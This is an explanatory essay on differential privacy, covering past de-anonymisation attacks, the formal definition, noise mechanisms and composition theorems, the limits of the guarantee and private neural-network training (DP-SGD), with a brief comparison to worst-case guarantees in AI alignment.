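# Differential privacy as a worst-case definition adopted by machine learning, and its comparison with AI alignment

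## What differential privacy promises

A computation on personal data is differentially private if its results have almost the same probabilities whether or not any one person's data is included. This holds whatever the reader of the results already knows. Organisations usually meet this mathematical condition by adding a measured amount of random noise to what they publish. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, a 2006 paper by Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, introduced the definition for databases that answer statistical questions. The US Census Bureau later adopted it for the 2020 census, and machine-learning researchers adopted it to train models on sensitive data.

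It is a demanding condition, and it came after a run of weaker protections that failed.

### How anonymised data failed

The simplest way to protect people in a dataset is to delete their names. In 1997 the state of Massachusetts gave researchers its employees' health records with the names removed, and the governor, William Weld, assured the public that nobody could identify an individual. A few days later he received his own health record. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, had identified it by matching the sex, date of birth and ZIP code left in the records against the voter roll (Freiberger, 2024, *Differential privacy*). Attacks that join two datasets on the details they share are called linkage attacks.

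Sweeney and Pierangela Samarati proposed a remedy in 1998, k-anonymity. The publisher decides which attributes an outsider might know (the "quasi-identifiers", such as age and postcode) and coarsens them until every row matches at least k − 1 others on those attributes. The sensitive column, such as a diagnosis, usually stays exact. Suppose that in a 4-anonymous table, the four patients in their thirties who share a coarsened postcode all have cancer. Anyone who knows that a 35-year-old neighbour is in the table learns her diagnosis without finding her row. Researchers call this a homogeneity attack. According to *Disclosure Risk from Homogeneity Attack in Differentially Private Frequency Distribution* (2021), it prompted a stricter rule, ℓ-diversity, under which each group must contain several different sensitive values.

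The stricter rule did not protect people who appeared in two tables. Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, describe two hospitals in one city that each publish an anonymised discharge table. Alice's employer knows her age (28), her ZIP code and that she visited both hospitals. Alice's details match four rows in one table and six in the other, and AIDS is the only condition on both lists, so the employer can infer that she has it. To measure how often this happens, the researchers took two census extracts, drew from each a pair of samples with 5,000 people in common, anonymised the samples separately at k = 5 and intersected the results. This revealed the exact occupation, which they treated as the secret, of about 12% of the shared people in one extract and about 60% in the other. ℓ-diversity and a further refinement,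 t-closeness, also failed to prevent disclosure. Ganta and colleagues fairly note that these schemes were not designed for independent releases, but a hospital cannot know what other hospitals will publish later.

Defenders of k-anonymity also replied that the datasets in the well-known attacks had never been properly anonymised by experts. Cohen (2022), in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, therefore chose one that had. Harvard and MIT had released records of 476,532 students on their EdX teaching platform at k = 5, with their lawyers' guidance, to comply with the US law on educational records. Cohen searched LinkedIn, where people list the certificates they have earned, for 135 of the most distinctive students and matched only three. The released data showed that each of the three had enrolled in a course and not finished it, which was not on their LinkedIn profiles. The estimated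 confidence in the matches is 90–95%, because the university's ethics board did not allow Cohen to contact the students. Still, 9,125 students were unique on the full set of attributes that the publishers had thought potentially public, even after allowing for missing entries.

Cohen also proved more generally that k-anonymity can fail even when the publisher treats every attribute as a quasi-identifier. Publishers want to keep data useful, so their algorithms tend to coarsen no more than k-anonymity requires. If an algorithm coarsened an entry, an attacker can therefore infer that the rows in that group differed there. The proof relies on specially constructed data, so it shows that k-anonymity needs unstated assumptions about the data, but not how often real tables violate them.

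Film ratings are hard to divide into identifying and harmless attributes. In October 2006 Netflix offered $1 million for a better recommendation algorithm and released some 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers with the names removed. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that almost any few ratings can identify a subscriber's record. An attacker who knew eight of a subscriber's ratings, with dates accurate to within 14 days, could single out 99% of the records, even if two of the ratings were completely wrong. For 68%, two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough. Narayanan and Shmatikov also compared the Netflix data with the public ratings of a few dozen Internet Movie Database users. They matched two of these users to Netflix records, by margins of 28 and 15 standard deviations over the next-best candidate, though they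 had no independent confirmation of the matches. From one matched record they inferred the person's politics and guessed at his religion, neither of which his public ratings revealed.

Publishing only totals and averages can still reveal one person's data. The average income of a town, together with the average of everyone except one resident, gives that resident's income by subtraction. Adding a small error to each answer does not prevent such disclosures, as Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved in 2003. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) gives a short version of the argument. Each of n people has one secret bit, and the attacker knows everything else about them. He asks, for every possible subset of the people, how many have the bit set to 1, and every answer has an error of at most αn. He then writes down any list of n bits consistent with all the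 answers. This list is wrong about at most 4αn people. If it were wrong about more, it would have 0 in place of 1 for more than 2αn people, or 1 in place of 0 for more than 2αn. The attacker asked about exactly that group, and his list's count for it would differ from the true count by more than 2αn. But both counts are within αn of the same published answer, so they can differ by at most 2αn.

With 1,000 people and every count off by up to 50, an attacker gets at least 800 of the secrets right. For n people, the attack needs 2ⁿ questions, far too many to ask in practice. Dinur and Nissim also had a faster version, which uses ordinary linear programming and a number of random questions proportional to n, and succeeds when the errors are well below √n. For 10,000 people, √n is 100, or 1% of the total, and published statistics are often more exact than that. The Census Bureau tried a reconstruction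 on its own published tables in 2018, and the result moved it towards differential privacy.

Preventing reconstruction is also too weak a requirement. As Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues point out, an agency could answer every question using only a random half of its records. The secrets in the unused half could not be recovered, but the people in the used half might have no protection.

### The definition

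Call two datasets neighbouring if they differ in the data of one protected unit, which for now means one person. A randomised algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The data are fixed, and the probabilities come only from the algorithm's random choices. For any result or set of results, changing one person's data can multiply the probability by at most e^ε, plus a small extra amount δ. The bound also limits how far the probability can fall, because D and D′ can trade places in the formula. Dwork and colleagues wrote the condition without δ, as a limit of ε on the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, and called it "ε-indistinguishability". The form with δ is a later relaxation.

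Epsilon (ε) bounds how much one person's data can matter, and smaller values mean more privacy. The factor e^ε is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, about 2.7 at ε = 1, and about 22,000 at ε = 10. Dwork and colleagues call ε a parameter "chosen by policy", and they explain that it cannot be as tiny as the error terms in cryptography, because any database of n people can be turned into any other by replacing at most n people, one at a time. If each replacement changed the output by much less than 1/n, all databases would give practically the same output, and nobody could learn anything from it.

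Delta (δ) is the slack in the inequality, and a sensible value is far smaller than 1/n, where n is the number of people in the dataset. An example from the 2006 paper is an algorithm that picks one person at random and publishes that person's full record. Changing one person's data affects the output only if that person is picked, which happens with probability 1/n. The algorithm therefore satisfies the inequality with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, although it exposes someone every time it runs. With δ = 0 it fails for every ε, because the record it publishes can have probability zero under the neighbouring dataset, and any multiple of zero is still zero.

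The definition is strong because it covers every pair of neighbouring datasets, including pairs that look nothing like the actual data. A town that wants to publish its mean income with differential privacy must fix a cap on incomes and add enough noise to hide a resident who earns the cap, even in a year when nobody there does. By contrast, k-anonymity is a property of a finished table, and a procedure that leaks information can still produce a table that looks harmless.

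The guarantee also covers every set of outputs, however improbable. A procedure that protects privacy in 999 of 1,000 runs but prints a patient's file in the other does not satisfy the definition with δ = 0.

These two conditions imply a third, that the bound holds against every attacker. The inequality does not depend on the attacker's knowledge, skill or computing power, so it still holds if he has more of these than expected. Ganta and colleagues proved that, whatever the attacker believes about the database beforehand, if he updates on the output by Bayes' rule, his conclusions stay close to those he would have reached had a person's record been replaced with a default value. He may still learn a good deal about that person from general facts that the data support, such as that smokers get heart disease, because he would have learned these without her record too. When several releases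 use the same people's data, the privacy losses add up in a way that can be calculated in advance.

The unit of privacy is whatever must change to make two datasets neighbours, and a person is only one possible choice. Dwork and colleagues discuss a social network whose entries are links between people, so the guarantee hides any single friendship. It hides a person with 200 friends much less well, because removing all her links takes 200 steps and the bound grows to 200ε. A reader therefore learns very little from an ε with no stated unit. Some authors also define neighbours by replacing a record, and others by adding or removing one. A replacement is one removal and one addition, so a guarantee of ε for adding or removing a record gives 2ε for replacing one.

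### A worked example: randomised response

A survey asks whether people regularly use illegal drugs. Each respondent tosses a coin in private. On heads she answers truthfully. On tails she tosses again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth. So she gives the true answer with probability 3/4 and the false one with probability 1/4. Sociologists and statisticians have used schemes like this, called randomised response, since the 1960s.

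The dataset is a single person's answer, so the only pair of neighbours to check is "user" and "non-user". The output "yes" has probability 3/4 for a user and 1/4 for a non-user, a ratio of 3. The output "no" has these probabilities reversed, so the ratio is again 3. The remaining sets of outputs, both answers together or neither, have the same probability for a user as for a non-user. The scheme therefore satisfies the definition with δ = 0 and e^ε = 3, so ε = ln 3, about 1.1.

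Suppose an attacker thinks a respondent is 10% likely to be a user, then sees that she answered "yes". The probability of a true "yes" was 0.10 × 0.75 = 0.075, and the probability of a false one was 0.90 × 0.25 = 0.225. The true "yes" makes up a quarter of the 0.30 total, so his estimate rises to 25%. The scheme allows no larger increase, because it lets his odds, initially 1 to 9, grow at most threefold. If she had answered "no", his estimate would have fallen to about 3.6%.

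The same arithmetic works for any ε, taking δ = 0 and an attacker who already knows everybody else's data:

| ε | Largest factor on the odds (e^ε) | A 10% suspicion rises to at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 10.9% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 23.2% |
| ln 3 ≈ 1.1 | 3 | 25% |
| 3 | 20 | 69.1% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.7% |

These are upper bounds, and a real attacker may fall well short of them. But at ε = 8 the inequality alone rules out very little.

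The people running the survey can still estimate how common drug use is. If a share p of respondents use drugs, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2, so 350 "yes" answers out of 1,000 give an estimate of p = 20%. The randomness makes this estimate less precise. If the respondents are a random sample, its standard error is about 3 percentage points, compared with 1.3 if everyone had told the truth.

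A small change to the coins shows why the definition covers every output. In the version that Freiberger describes, heads means "say yes regardless" and tails means "tell the truth". A "yes" now reveals less than before, raising the 10% suspicion only to about 18%. But a "no" can come only from a non-user, so the ratio for that output is infinite and no finite ε holds. Someone worried only about police reading the "yes" answers might reasonably prefer Freiberger's version. The definition treats embarrassing and innocent answers alike, which is part of what makes it general but is sometimes a drawback.

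### Threat models, worst cases and averages

A threat model states what an attacker knows, can do and wants. Dwork and Naor argue in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* that any rigorous treatment of privacy must specify what counts as a failure, how powerful the adversary is and what outside information he has. Much of the dispute over k-anonymity was about outside information, since its users assume the attacker knows only the listed quasi-identifiers. Cohen notes that the European data protection regulation considers only means of attack "reasonably likely to be used", while the US law on educational records assumes an attacker without personal knowledge of the circumstances. Differential privacy allows for an attacker who has all possible outside information. However, Dwork and colleagues assume that a trusted server holds the raw data, so their model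 does not cover a thief who copies the database or a dishonest administrator. Randomised response does not require a trusted server, because respondents randomise their answers before reporting them.

Differential privacy gives a worst-case guarantee, meaning a claim that holds for every case in a stated set, including the least favourable. An average-case evaluation measures performance on a sample of cases and reports the mean. The Netflix Prize dataset illustrates both approaches. The contest ranked entries by their root mean squared error on ratings that Netflix had kept back, and in November 2007 the leaders had an error of about 0.87. An entry could predict one unusual subscriber's ratings very badly with almost no effect on its score. When Narayanan and Shmatikov studied the dataset's privacy risks, they explicitly asked whether any subscriber had anything to fear, rather than whether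 the average subscriber did.

Machine learning mostly relies on average performance, partly because nobody has a formal definition of "photograph of a cat" against which to prove a classifier correct, and nobody can list all the photographs it will be given. A benchmark, a fixed set of test cases with a score, also costs little to run and lets two laboratories compare their systems on the same terms. The score is a sound prediction if future cases resemble the test cases, but it can be misleading if they don't, especially when somebody chooses them deliberately. A score of 99% also doesn't show whether the failures are spread across all users or concentrated on one kind of user.

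AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. It is difficult partly because intentions are hard to state exactly, and partly because a system that behaves well on every case people have checked may behave differently on the next one. For that reason, some alignment researchers want worst-case guarantees. In privacy, such a guarantee went from a theorem into neural-network training and official statistics. Privacy researchers could fully describe the attacker and write the failure they feared as one inequality. No such inequality has been generally accepted for a system doing something its users did not intend. The question for the comparison is how much of the difference in adoption this explains, and how much came from other factors, such as embarrassing attacks on real data, legal duties to protect records, and a loss of accuracy that some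 organisations were willing to accept.

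## What the proofs establish, and what they leave out

Differential privacy is defined as a condition on an algorithm. The definition doesn't specify how to add noise or how to total the privacy loss over many publications, but short proofs settle both. It also doesn't explain plainly what an attacker can still learn, and researchers still argue about that.

### Noise scaled to sensitivity

Any useful algorithm that meets the definition needs some randomness. If a deterministic algorithm gives different outputs on two databases, then changing one database into the other, one person's row at a time, must change the output at some step. The databases just before and after that step are neighbours, differing only in one person's row. An attacker who has narrowed the possibilities to those two can learn that person's data from the output.

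The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity of the published quantity, which is the most that one unit's data can change it. For a numerical function f, the sensitivity Δ is the largest value of |f(D) − f(D′)| over all neighbouring datasets. A count has sensitivity 1, because adding or removing one person changes it by at most 1. The standard method, called the Laplace mechanism, comes from the 2006 paper by Dwork and colleagues. It adds noise from a Laplace distribution, whose density is (1/(2b))·e^(−|x|/b), where b sets the width of the curve and equals Δ/ε.

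The proof takes a few lines. The density for publishing the value t from database D is proportional to e^(−|t − f(D)|·ε/Δ). Dividing by the density for the same t under D′ gives

e^((|t − f(D′)| − |t − f(D)|)·ε/Δ).

The distances from t to f(D) and f(D′) differ by at most the distance between f(D) and f(D′), which is at most Δ. So for every t, the exponent is at most ε and the ratio is at most e^ε. Integrating over any set S of values gives the inequality in the definition, with δ = 0.

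Suppose a clinic publishes the number of its patients who have diabetes, at ε = 0.5. The noise added to the count has scale b = 2 and a standard deviation of about 2.8. Any published count is at most e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely with a given patient in the data as without her. The noise exceeds 3b in size with probability e^(−3), so the published count is within 6 of the truth about 95% of the time. The noise would be the same size for a whole country, so it matters much more when the true count is 40 than when it is 3 million.

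Publishing a whole table of counts can cause no more privacy loss than publishing a single count. If each person falls in only one cell, adding or removing someone changes one cell by 1, so the sensitivity of the table is still 1. At ε = 1, a census office could publish how often each of 10,000 first names occurs in a country of 300 million, and with 95% probability no figure would be off by more than about 12.

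If a town of 10,000 caps incomes at $500,000, replacing one resident can shift the mean income by up to $50, and at ε = 0.5 the noise has a scale of $100, which is tolerable. Averages over small groups are much less accurate. *Differential Privacy: General Inferential Limits via Intervals of Measures* (Bailie and Gong, 2023) gives the extreme case of a single person's number, limited to the range 0 to 6. At ε = 1 the noise has a standard deviation of about 8.5, more than the whole range.

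The proof also assumes exact real numbers, but computers round them. Ilya Mironov showed that this rounding can let a careless implementation produce outputs from one database that are impossible from its neighbour. The ratio of the two probabilities is then infinite, so the guarantee fails even though the proof is correct.

### Post-processing and composition

Post-processing is any computation on a private output that does not touch the data again, and it cannot weaken the guarantee. Let A be an (ε, δ)-private algorithm and g any function of its output. For a set S of final results, let T be the set of outputs that g turns into a member of S. Then

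Pr[g(A(D)) ∈ S] = Pr[A(D) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ T] + δ = e^ε · Pr[g(A(D′)) ∈ S] + δ.

If g itself uses random choices, it amounts to picking one of several fixed functions at random, and the inequality survives the averaging.

This defeats linkage attacks. Matching a private output against a voter roll, a film database or anything published in the future does not use the protected data, so the attacker gains nothing beyond what ε and δ already allow. The publisher can also round a negative count up to zero without weakening the guarantee. But a publisher who compares the noisy counts with the true ones and redraws those that look too far off is using the protected data again, and the theorem no longer applies.

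Composition covers repeated publication. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives the example of an employer who receives regular counts of staff in cancer treatment because it pays for their health benefits. If the count rises on the day an employee takes off for a medical appointment, the employer can infer that the employee is being treated for cancer, though each count looked harmless on its own. Adding separate noise to each count makes the difference between two counts noisy too.

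Under the basic rule, epsilons add. With independent noise, the probability of a series of outputs is the product of their separate probabilities, so the ratios multiply: e^(ε₁) times e^(ε₂) is e^(ε₁ + ε₂). Deltas add as well. The rule still holds if the attacker chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers, and if the data are held by several organisations unaware of each other. K-anonymity has no such rule, so the two hospitals' k-anonymous tables could together expose their shared patients.

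Steinke proves that the basic composition rule cannot be improved in general while δ = 0. Suppose one person's presence raises each of k counts by 1, and the publisher adds Laplace noise of scale k/ε to each. If every published figure lands above its true count, every ratio is at its maximum and the product is exactly e^ε. This requires all k noise terms to be positive, so the whole bound is determined by an event with probability 2^(−k), which is less than one in 10³⁰ for 100 counts.

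Allowing a small δ lets the analysis ignore such events. The advanced composition theorem states that k releases, each ε-private, are together (ε′, δ′)-private for any δ′ above zero, with

ε′ = ε·√(2k·ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

For 100 releases at ε = 0.1, the basic rule gives a total ε of 10. With δ′ = 10⁻⁵, the square root is about 48, so the first term is 4.8. The second term is 1.05, and the total is about 5.9. The bound on the ratio of probabilities falls from about 22,000 to about 350, apart from the δ′.

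The advanced rule can give a smaller total than the basic one because shifts in opposite directions partly cancel. A single release at ε = 0.1 can shift the evidence by at most 0.1 on the logarithmic scale, and the shift is towards the wrong database nearly as often as towards the right one. The average shift towards the right one is at most ε(e^ε − 1), about 0.01, and the random variation around that average grows only with the square root of the number of releases. At these settings, the advanced rule's total is smaller only from the 29th release onwards.

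Gaussian noise benefits more from this effect. Steinke shows that if a publisher adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to a quantity of sensitivity Δ, the logarithm of the ratio is itself normally distributed, with mean ρ = Δ²/(2σ²) and variance 2ρ. A normal distribution has no upper limit, so Gaussian noise never satisfies the definition with δ = 0. The smallest valid δ for a given ε is

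δ = Q((ε − ρ)/√(2ρ)) − e^ε · Q((ε + ρ)/√(2ρ)),

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. For one count at ε = 0.5, σ = 8 gives a δ of about one in a million. Laplace noise does the same job with a standard deviation of 2.8 and no δ, so for a single count the Gaussian is a bad bargain.

Gaussian noise is the better choice when one person may affect 100 counts. Laplace noise must be scaled to the sum of the changes, which is 100, so at a total ε of 0.5 its standard deviation is about 283. Gaussian noise is scaled to the length of the vector of changes, which is √100 = 10, so σ = 80 is enough for the same ε and δ as before. Private training of a neural network releases very long lists of numbers thousands of times, so its designers use Gaussian noise and more precise methods of accounting for privacy loss.

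### Two readings of "all attackers"

Most encryption is safe only as long as certain calculations stay too slow to finish. Nearly all the standard differentially private algorithms keep their guarantees even against an attacker with unlimited computing power, as Dwork and Roth (2014) note in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*. There are two common ways to express what such an attacker can still achieve.

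One is as a hypothesis test. An attacker sees an output and must decide whether the data were D, with a particular woman's record, or D′, without it. Whatever his method, it amounts to a set S of outputs on which he answers "D". His true positive rate is the probability of landing in S when the data are D, and his false positive rate is the same probability when they are D′. Putting these into the definition gives

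true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ.

At ε = 0.5 and δ = 0, an attacker who accepts false alarms 1% of the time detects a woman who is in the data at most 1.65% of the time. If the databases with and without her are equally likely beforehand, he guesses right at most 62% of the time, or 73% at ε = 1. At ε = 8, the definition permits an attack that detects her almost every time with 1% false alarms. Because the limit is on error rates, an experimenter can test it, and an attack that reliably beats it disproves the claimed ε.

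Bailie and Gong prove that the limit applies to honest analysts too. Suppose a researcher tests a hypothesis on private output, and the datasets that the rival hypotheses allow can differ in all n records. If her test raises a false alarm with probability α, it detects a real effect with probability at most α·e^(nε). With ten participants, ε = 0.1 and α = 5%, that is under 14%, so the study is hardly worth running. With 1,000 participants the factor is e^100 and the limit no longer matters, so the same mathematics that protects one person still lets researchers learn about a large population. Bailie and Gong also show that nobody can tighten these limits without further assumptions, because Laplace noise on a count can reach them.

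The Bayesian reading, which the survey example illustrated, is that an attacker's odds can change by at most a factor of e^ε. It assumes that δ = 0 and that he knows every record except one. Under these assumptions, an attacker who starts in doubt never becomes certain, because any output that is possible with one value of the remaining record is also possible with the other. With δ above zero, he occasionally can become certain. The theorem needs the assumption that he knows every other record, even though that knowledge seems to favor him.

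### Why an attacker always learns something

A stronger promise would be that the attacker learns nothing about a person from the published statistics. In the 1970s the statistician Tore Dalenius defined disclosure roughly as any case where a publication lets someone determine a person's data more accurately than they could without it. He saw at once that eliminating disclosure altogether might mean giving up statistics (Bailie, Gong and Meng, 2024, *How Does Differential Privacy Limit Disclosure Risk*).

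Dwork and Naor proved that publishing useful statistics can reveal private facts about a person to an attacker who has the right outside information. Suppose an attacker knows that his neighbour earns exactly $3,000 more than the town's average income, but does not know the average. When the town publishes the average, he can work out her income, even if she is not in the town's data.

The general proof replaces the note with an encrypted message. A useful database must teach its reader facts that he could not have predicted, and Dwork and Naor use these facts as an encryption key. Someone encrypts a secret about the neighbour with this key and gives the result to the attacker, who can read it only with the database. So for every useful publication, some piece of outside information turns it into a disclosure. Encryption does not face this problem, because the intended reader and the eavesdropper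 are different people. A statistical agency's reader may also be its attacker, so the agency cannot withhold information from the attacker without withholding it from the reader.

Nobody is likely to meet that encrypted message in practice, but an ordinary medical study can have the same effect. Suppose a study establishes that smoking causes cancer. Mr X's insurer knows he smokes and raises his premium, whether or not he took part in the study.

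Differential privacy limits only the harm that comes from a person's own record being in a study. By the post-processing theorem, this limit holds whatever an insurer does with the results. If the chance of a higher premium would be 10% without the person's record, then at ε = 0.5 it is at most 16.5% with it. People who share a damaging trait may reasonably think this is too little, since it does not protect them from a true finding about the trait. A rule that did would also have stopped the research on smoking.

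### Correlated records and groups

An inference that depends on data about particular people is harder to dismiss than one that depends on a general fact. Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala raised this objection in 2011. Suppose a contagious disease infects either everybody in a household of ten or nobody, and Bob lives there. Someone asks how many people in the household have the disease and gets an answer with Laplace noise at ε = 0.5. The true count is either 0 or 10, so an answer of 10 or more is e^5, or about 148, times as likely if the household is infected. After such an answer, an attacker who thought Bob had a 10% chance of being ill would raise that to 94%, although the limit in the earlier table is about 15% at ε = 0.5.

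That smaller figure assumed an attacker who knows everybody else's record. Bailie and colleagues show that, for attackers in general, the probability they assign to a fact about one person can grow by a factor of up to e^(nε), where n is the number of records. The factor approaches this limit as the records come closer to determining one another. Oddly, they note, the best-informed attacker is the easiest to guard against. An attacker who already knows that the other nine members of Bob's household are ill can infer that Bob is too, so the count cannot tell him much.

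The usual defence is to compare the attacker's conclusion with the one he would have reached without Bob's record, as the theorem of Ganta and colleagues does. Had Bob stayed out of the data, the true count would have been 0 or 9, and a high answer would have made the attacker about 91% confident instead of 94%, so Bob's own record made little difference. The guarantee works if Bob wanted to avoid revealing the fact by taking part, but not if he wanted nobody to find out. A publisher who tells him that differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about him is misleading him.

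A publisher can instead make the household the unit of privacy. If the unit remains one person, a group of k people gets only kε, just as a person with 200 friends gets only 200ε when the unit is one friendship. Advanced composition limits one person's total ε over 100 releases at ε = 0.1 to about 5.9, but it doesn't improve the guarantee for groups, so a single release at ε = 0.1 gives a group of 100 people only ε = 10. When δ is above zero, the guarantee weakens further because the group's δ is k·e^((k−1)ε)·δ. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, a family of ten gets ε = 10 and δ ≈ 0.08.

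The privacy guarantee has to weaken as groups get larger if the data are to be useful. Replacing every cancer patient in a survey with a healthy teenager, for example, should change the results. The definition leaves the publisher to choose how large a group to hide, and that choice cannot be derived from a theorem.

### Assuming a weaker attacker

Many practitioners complain instead that the definition protects against too much. *Why not differential privacy?*, by the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines, concedes that an attacker could realistically know everyone else's data only by having the database, which would leave little to protect. Also, if an algorithm violates the definition at ε = 15, that proves only that the ratio exceeds e^15 for some output and some pair of databases. The databases may be absurd, the output may almost never occur, and attackers may be unable to recognise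 it. The town still has to add enough noise to hide a hypothetical top earner who does not live there.

Researchers have therefore tried to relax the definition. Some versions average the privacy loss over the algorithm's possible outputs, while still covering every pair of neighbouring datasets. These work well, and designers of private training methods often use one of them, Rényi differential privacy. Other versions average over people, who are assumed to come from a known distribution, and this can leave unusual people with no protection. A third kind no longer assumes an all-knowing attacker and represents the attacker's uncertainty with a probability distribution. Under one such definition, noiseless privacy, even an exact count can qualify, because the attacker's uncertainty about everyone else hides each person in it.

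Guarantees of the last kind do not compose. Each exact count in the employer's series might meet such a definition on its own, but comparing the counts from before and after a new employee joined reveals her information. Desfontaines notes that these guarantees are also brittle, because the publisher must guess what every possible attacker knows, and a slightly wrong guess can invalidate the whole guarantee.

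Steinke and Ullman (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Average-Case Differential Privacy*, explain why ordinary statistical assumptions don't carry over to privacy definitions. Assuming that heights follow a bell curve is a claim about nature, and if it is slightly wrong, the estimated average barely changes. In a privacy definition, the same assumption becomes a claim about the attacker, who will look for cases where it fails. In their example, a publisher releases the average wealth of 100 Amazon employees with COVID-19, adding only enough noise to protect typical people. If that average is above a billion dollars, everyone knows that Jeff Bezos is ill.

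A careful publisher would not average such skewed data, and Steinke and Ullman admit that the example is contrived. Their other example does not depend on outliers. Each of n people has d features and one secret label, all independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, as the publisher correctly assumes. The analyst multiplies each person's features by a weight and by that person's label, then adds up the results for everyone. The total roughly measures how well a linear formula predicts the label. If the weights are independent of everyone's data, one person typically changes the total by about √d, so the publisher adds noise of that order.

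Suppose the analyst knows one woman's features and uses them as the weights. Each of her features times its weight is 1, so she contributes +d or −d, depending on her secret label. The other people contribute a random total of about √(nd). With 100 people and 10,000 features, she contributes +10,000 or −10,000, while the others contribute a total of about 1,000 in either direction. The publisher's noise of about 100 is too small to hide her label, so the analyst can infer it. Noise that satisfies the ordinary definition would be around 10,000, enough to hide it. With genetic data, a relative's features might be close enough to use instead of her own.

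A publisher could reasonably reply that its own staff choose the weights, and Steinke and Ullman accept that average-case definitions may suit particular applications. But the publisher must then ensure that no weight ever depends on the data, and in machine learning the weights usually do. Neither example shows how often real attackers could exploit the gap, which is a question for experiments. Desfontaines objects to leaving the question to experiments, because that asks the people in the data to produce an attack before anyone takes the risk seriously, when the organisation publishing the data ought to show that it is safe.

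Steinke and Ullman recommend guaranteeing privacy in the worst case and using assumptions about the data only to predict accuracy. Suppose a town wants to publish its mean income and believes nobody earns more than $500,000. It can cap incomes at that amount before adding noise. If the belief is right, the cap changes nothing and the published mean is close to the truth. If a billionaire has moved in, the published mean is too low, but the noise still protects the billionaire's privacy.

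## How a neural network is trained with a privacy guarantee

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training sets those numbers from examples. A published network is therefore computed from its training data, as the town's published mean income is computed from its residents' incomes. The publisher could train the network as usual and then add noise to the finished parameters, but the noise would have to match their sensitivity, and nobody has a useful bound on that for neural networks. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, explain that noise scaled to an overly cautious bound would destroy the model's usefulness. They instead limit each example's influence at every step of training, which makes the sensitivity of that step easy to bound, and add noise there. Their method, differentially private stochastic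 gradient descent (DP-SGD), is now the standard one.

### One step of training

Ordinary training uses a loss function, which measures how wrong the network is on an example. The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter increased. Training software averages the gradients over a batch of examples, moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats with a new batch. This is called stochastic gradient descent, and one full pass through the data is called an epoch.

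For private training, the trainer also chooses a clipping norm C, a noise multiplier σ and an expected batch size b. With N examples in the dataset, each step works as follows:

1. Put each example in the batch independently with probability q = b/N.
2. Compute the gradient of every example in the batch separately.
3. Measure the length of each gradient (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). If it exceeds C, shrink the whole gradient until its length is C.
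4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry of the total.
5. Divide by b and move the parameters a small distance against the result.

Suppose a network has two parameters, C and σ are both 1, and a batch of three examples has the gradients (3, 4), (0.3, −0.4) and (−6, 8). Their lengths are 5, 0.5 and 10. Clipping turns the first into (0.6, 0.8) and the third into (−0.6, 0.8), and leaves the second unchanged. The total is (0.3, 1.2), and the noise might turn it into (1.0, 0.7). Without the first example, the total would have been (−0.3, 0.4), which is a distance of 1 from (0.3, 1.2).

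Clipping limits every gradient to length C, so no example can move the total by more than C. This holds for any architecture and any parameter values, even if someone designed an example to have an enormous gradient, so proving it doesn't require understanding the network. Many people who train networks already clip gradients to keep training stable, but they usually clip the average of the batch. That limits the size of the step but not any one example's share of it, so a single extreme example could still determine the step's direction.

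In the toy example, the noise hides each example but also most of what the three had in common. With a larger batch, the shared part of the gradients adds up while the noise stays the same size, so private training works best with very large batches. If the clipping threshold C is too small, the average clipped gradient can point in quite a different direction from the true one, but a larger C requires more noise. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients.

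The second operation was awkward in practice because standard software computed only the average gradient of a batch. Abadi and colleagues therefore added an operator to TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, that returned each example's gradient separately. The operator did not handle convolutional layers, the parts of an image network that detect local patterns, so for their colour-photograph experiments they copied those layers from a network trained on a public dataset and trained only the rest privately.

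The privacy proof treats the whole run as a long series of noisy totals, each depending on the ones before. Composition gives a guarantee for the whole series, which extends to the finished network because the network is post-processing of the series. The guarantee therefore holds even against an attacker who sees every noisy total, knows the training procedure and controls all the other training data. Most attackers will see only the finished network. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Annamalai as showing that the guarantee against them is in general no better, unless one makes further assumptions about the loss function.

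### From convex problems to neural networks

Williams and McSherry were the first to study gradient descent with noisy updates. Several groups then developed versions for stochastic gradient descent, including Song, Chaudhuri and Sarwate in *Stochastic gradient descent with differentially private updates* (2013). Bassily, Smith and Thakurta worked out how accurate such a method could be in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (2014). Their algorithm picks one random example per step, adds noise to its gradient and updates the parameters. It runs for n² steps on n examples, so a dataset of 1,000 examples needs a million steps and uses each example about 1,000 times. The total privacy loss from so many steps would normally exceed any reasonable limit, but Bassily and colleagues showed that choosing the example at random makes the loss from each step much smaller.

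They assumed that the loss is convex, meaning roughly that going downhill always leads to the lowest point, and that no example's gradient can exceed a fixed length. Under these assumptions, they proved that the method's total loss exceeds the best possible by about √p/ε for p parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, and that no private algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

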